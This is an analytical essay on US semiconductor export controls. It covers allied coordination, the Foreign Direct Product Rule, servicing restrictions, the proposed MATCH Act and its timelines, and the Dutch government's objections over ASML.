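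Dual-use goods are more relevant to technology denial than trade as a whole. Peterson studied post-Cold War exports of these goods in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*. He found that third parties exported fewer dual-use goods to a target when US sanctions stigmatised it and signalled that selling it such goods would undermine American policy.

This seems to contradict Golub, who found that American allies exported more to countries under US sanctions. Both findings could be true if allies sell more cars and medicine but fewer machine tools, or if most third parties sell less while a few allies sell more. Peterson's result gives some reason to think that companies are more cautious with sensitive goods than with ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that the maker of a particular machine will refuse to sell it.

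De-risking probably works best on companies with little at stake. A firm that sells the target $3 million of pumps a year may find it cheaper to stop than to pay a lawyer to check each order. ASML, which gets about a fifth of its revenue from China, can afford to find out exactly what it may sell. Penalties would then drive away many small suppliers and the trade figures would fall, but the few companies that matter most to the target would keep selling whatever the law allowed.

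Enforcement also changes between administrations. Two years into Donald Trump's first term, Early and Preble found that the Treasury's sanctions office had become more lenient than under earlier presidents, except towards foreign violators, whom it punished more strictly.

### Persuading allies, or paying them

An ally's own controls have practical advantages over American ones. Dutch officials can inspect ASML's factory and stop a shipment at Rotterdam without anyone disputing their authority. A company that helped shape its own government's rules is also less likely to look for a way around them.

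Getting an ally to adopt the same controls is difficult. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a coordination problem in which no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. Suppose a Japanese and a Korean company each earn $100 million a year selling similar cleaning tools to China. If only Japan bans the sales, its company loses $100 million and the Korean company gains most of it. Agreeing to ban the sales on the same day removes part of the objection, because although each company still loses $100 million, neither loses customers to the other.

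Stopping others from filling the gap does much less to answer the Dutch objection, because ASML has hardly any foreign rivals that could take its Chinese customers. The Netherlands would still be giving up a lot of business.

The sender could compensate foreign firms for the sales they give up. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from a Dutch technology news site, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. If a third of that were profit, full compensation would come to $3 billion a year, or $15 billion over five years. The real loss would be smaller, since ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere, but ASML would have an incentive to argue that it couldn't. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) calls ASML Europe's leading tech company, and Congress would have to explain why American taxpayers should pay it for machines it does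 not sell.

A sender could more plausibly offer smaller concessions, such as lower tariffs or the better access to American technology that Congress offered neutral countries during the CoCom era. But a tariff cut would not compensate ASML, which would still press its government to refuse.

### Extending American law abroad

If an ally refuses to cooperate, Washington can claim authority over the ally's products through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). CNAS notes that American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain, which gives these rules "enormous leverage". The United States already has most of the legal powers it would need, but the exemption for 33 countries protects Dutch and Japanese sales.

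If Washington removed Japan from that list, Tokyo Electron would need an American licence to sell a Japanese-built etching tool to a listed Chinese factory, and Washington could refuse. Shipping the tool without a licence would break American law, so the company would have to weigh its profit from the sale against the loss of American parts and customers.

A separate rule covers foreign products that contain controlled American parts, but normally only if the parts exceed a minimum share of the product's value, known as the de minimis threshold. If Washington lowered this threshold to zero, a $200 American part could bring a $50 million machine under American law.

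These rules have almost unlimited reach on paper, but they are hard to enforce. The Dutch government could tell ASML to ignore them, as European governments told their companies during the Soviet pipeline dispute. ASML would then have to break either Dutch or American law. Washington can act directly only on what it controls, such as parts that ship from America, sales to American customers and the work of American engineers. If a machine's only American link is a Taiwanese chip made on an American tool, Washington has a legal claim over the machine but no physical means of stopping its sale.

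Allies may also doubt that Washington will act. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Biden administration updated the chip controls every year from October 2022, while the Trump administration made no substantive change after December 2024 and considered loosening them. A foreign government that sees this has little reason to give up its company's sales to avoid an American rule that may never come.

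### Parts, repairs and the machines already in China

China has an estimated 270 ASML machines capable of 7 nm production. A ban on new sales leaves them running, but a ban on maintenance would affect all of them at once. If a tenth of the working machines broke down each year and Chinese engineers could not repair them, about 197 would still be running after three years (270 × 0.9³). Nobody has published a reliable failure rate, and Chinese technicians would learn to fix more faults over time.

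Restricting parts can also slow the target's own toolmakers. A ban on complete foreign tools brings them customers, but they would find it harder to fill the new orders without foreign lasers, optics and power supplies. If the sender bans only complete tools, it helps create demand for these toolmakers' products while still supplying the parts they need to meet it.

Smugglers can get around controls on parts. Engineers can get around controls on servicing by working remotely. If an engineer in Veldhoven helps a Chinese customer over a video call, customs officers have nothing to inspect.

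### Whole countries or named companies

A sender can ban exports of a tool to all of China or only to certain Chinese companies. The narrower ban costs the sender's allies less, but the listed companies can still get the tool through unlisted affiliates.

Suppose a toolmaker in an allied country sells $1 billion of equipment a year in China, including $200 million to factories making advanced chips. A ban on sales to those factories would cost it $200 million if it worked perfectly. If affiliates bought half of the banned equipment and passed it on, $100 million worth would still get through. A country-wide ban would stop that too, but it would cost the toolmaker the full $1 billion. The ally's government would be giving up $800 million of sales to factories making older chips to stop $100 million of diversion.

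That trade-off is easier to justify for a machine like an immersion scanner, which can make 7 nm chips wherever it is installed, than for a cleaning tool that China could soon build itself. The MATCH Act tries to make roughly this distinction.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The act's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, and members of both parties support it. The fullest public version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated April 20, which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in the Foreign Affairs Committee. This version would control "key chokepoint" equipment across all of China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia. A tool or component counts as a chokepoint if none of those countries makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product.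 The amendment also includes a minimum list of items that would be controlled regardless of what Chinese companies can make.

This test resembles the old principle of foreign availability but is stricter. The control would stay in place even if a Chinese machine were good enough for most factories, as long as the leading foreign product were still clearly better.

Much wider restrictions would apply to "key facilities", which include Chinese factories making advanced chips and every Chinese company that makes chipmaking tools. Allied governments would have to refuse licences by default for any tool or part destined for these facilities, even node-agnostic ones. They would also have to require a licence for servicing, which includes installation, calibration, remote troubleshooting, software updates and training, and so would cover help given by video call. Factories in China that foreign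 companies already own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt while they remain foreign-owned.

Tom's Hardware reported that the original version of the bill named two types of tool for a country-wide ban, immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which etch wafers at very low temperatures. An amendment then dropped the blanket ban on the etching tools. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, the sponsors wanted to stop five companies (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC) from buying equipment for older factories and moving it to more advanced ones.

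Accounts of the act usually give allies 150 days to match the American controls. That is the figure in the Office of Senator Andy Kim's statement on the Senate bill, and CNAS uses it too. The House substitute is more generous:

| Time after enactment | What the House substitute requires |
|---|---|
| At once | American officials start asking allies to adopt matching controls |
| 90 days | they review which tools and factories need controls |
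| 120 days | they report to Congress on the talks, including any incentives that allies may need |
| 240 days | they certify that all supplier allies have matched the controls, or list those that have not and extend American controls to their exports |
| 300 days | last possible date, if officials use the single 60-day extension |
| 5 years | the act expires |

To get the extension, officials must show Congress that an ally is taking concrete steps towards matching controls. The Commerce Department could control listed allies' exports by ending their exemptions, restricting American components or claiming jurisdiction over the tools. The text sets the de minimis threshold at zero and covers tools containing any chip that American technology presumably helped to make. An ally that later adopted the controls could get the American ones lifted, but they would return within 60 days if officials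 found it had weakened its own.

Nothing in the text sets aside money for the incentives. It relies on the threat.

The longer deadline gives both diplomats and Chinese buyers more time. At the 2024 pace of about 90 immersion machines a year, Chinese factories could buy another 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. The last figure is more than a fifth of the 343 immersion machines China is thought to have. The drafters saw this problem and also require officials who want the extension to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Restrictions on servicing would make the extra machines less useful but not worthless.

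### Its place in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, so members try to attach proposals that might not pass alone. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks reproduced a news report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which said the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. By mid-October the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

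As of December 8, 2026, the MATCH Act was not law and its place in the defence bill was in doubt. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on December 7 that Senator Banks had said export-control legislation from several Republicans was "baked into" the bill. Those Republicans included Pete Ricketts, who introduced the MATCH Act in the Senate with Kim. A day later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) cited Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, as saying that the act was too broad, needed amending and might slip to the following year. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for continued restrictions on advanced chip technology.

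### The argument between Washington and Europe

The sponsors mainly complain that American companies obey rules their foreign competitors don't face. Kim's office argues that this undermines the purpose of the controls. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, argues for the act in *PRIMER* (2026), but it misleadingly describes the gap as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China. American tools stay under American law after resale, and Congress worries most about sales of machines that Dutch and Japanese companies build themselves.

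A better case rests on ASML's older immersion machines, which remained on sale to much of China after years of negotiation, even though they can make 7 nm chips. If Washington thinks these machines matter as much as it says, asking the Dutch government again probably won't be enough.

The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides on export restrictions. The government rejected the act on grounds of sovereignty as well as the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In late November it took its campaign to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. Trade minister Sjoerdsma and prime minister Rob Jetten promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the act, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for December 9 and 10. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner,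 said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another.

The Dutch government already restricts the newer immersion machines, so none of this shows that it thinks they are harmless. A government can share American worries about Chinese chips and still refuse to let Congress set its export policy, partly because the next American demand might concern something it cares about more.

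Sjoerdsma also objected that the act would hurt European industry and put it at a disadvantage, Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. The act is supposed to create equal rules, and the House substitute forbids officials to use the extension in a way that would harm American technology leadership relative to allied companies. But the same rules can affect companies very differently. No American toolmaker sells lithography machines, so a country-wide ban on immersion machines would cost American toolmakers nothing directly. The amendment removed the ban on cryogenic etching tools, which would have affected American companies. The sponsors may have had good technical reasons for that change, but it makes the Dutch complaint harder to dismiss.

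If the threat succeeds, Washington never has to carry it out. The Netherlands could decide that it prefers controls run by its own officials to American ones, and adopt most of what the act demands. Public defiance makes that harder, because Jetten would have to explain to voters why he gave way to a law he promised to stop. The pressure that brings the Dutch to negotiate may therefore also reduce what they can concede.

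### Designing out American technology

William Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS argue that export controls push buyers away from American tools. When a foreign company "designs out" American parts, or removes them from its products, it is less exposed to American rules, and the sender loses both sales and leverage.

For example, suppose the invented toolmaker now sells 200 machines a year, including the 70 that go to the target at a profit of $5 million each. Every machine contains a $1 million American part. A Japanese part would do the same job for $1.2 million, but redesigning the machine to use it would cost $50 million. Without export controls, the company would not switch. If American controls on the part threaten its $350 million annual profit from the target, it can switch all 200 machines to the Japanese part at a cost of $90 million in the first year and $40 million a year after that.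 The American part maker would then lose $200 million of sales a year, although 130 of the 200 machines were never going to the target.

This escape works only if the part is the only reason American law covers the machine. The FDPR would usually still cover it because of its chips. To avoid the rule, the toolmaker would need chips from a factory without American equipment, and few such factories exist. A broad rule is therefore harder to design around than a narrow one, but it also depends more on legal claims and less on parts Washington can withhold.

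European and Japanese toolmakers would find it easier to remove American parts from their machines than YMTC did to remove American technology from its supply chain. They are not under a technology embargo, they can buy from one another, and they already make many of the pumps, valves, sensors and optics that go into their machines. If Congress forces their governments to follow American rules, the toolmakers will probably replace the American versions of these parts first.
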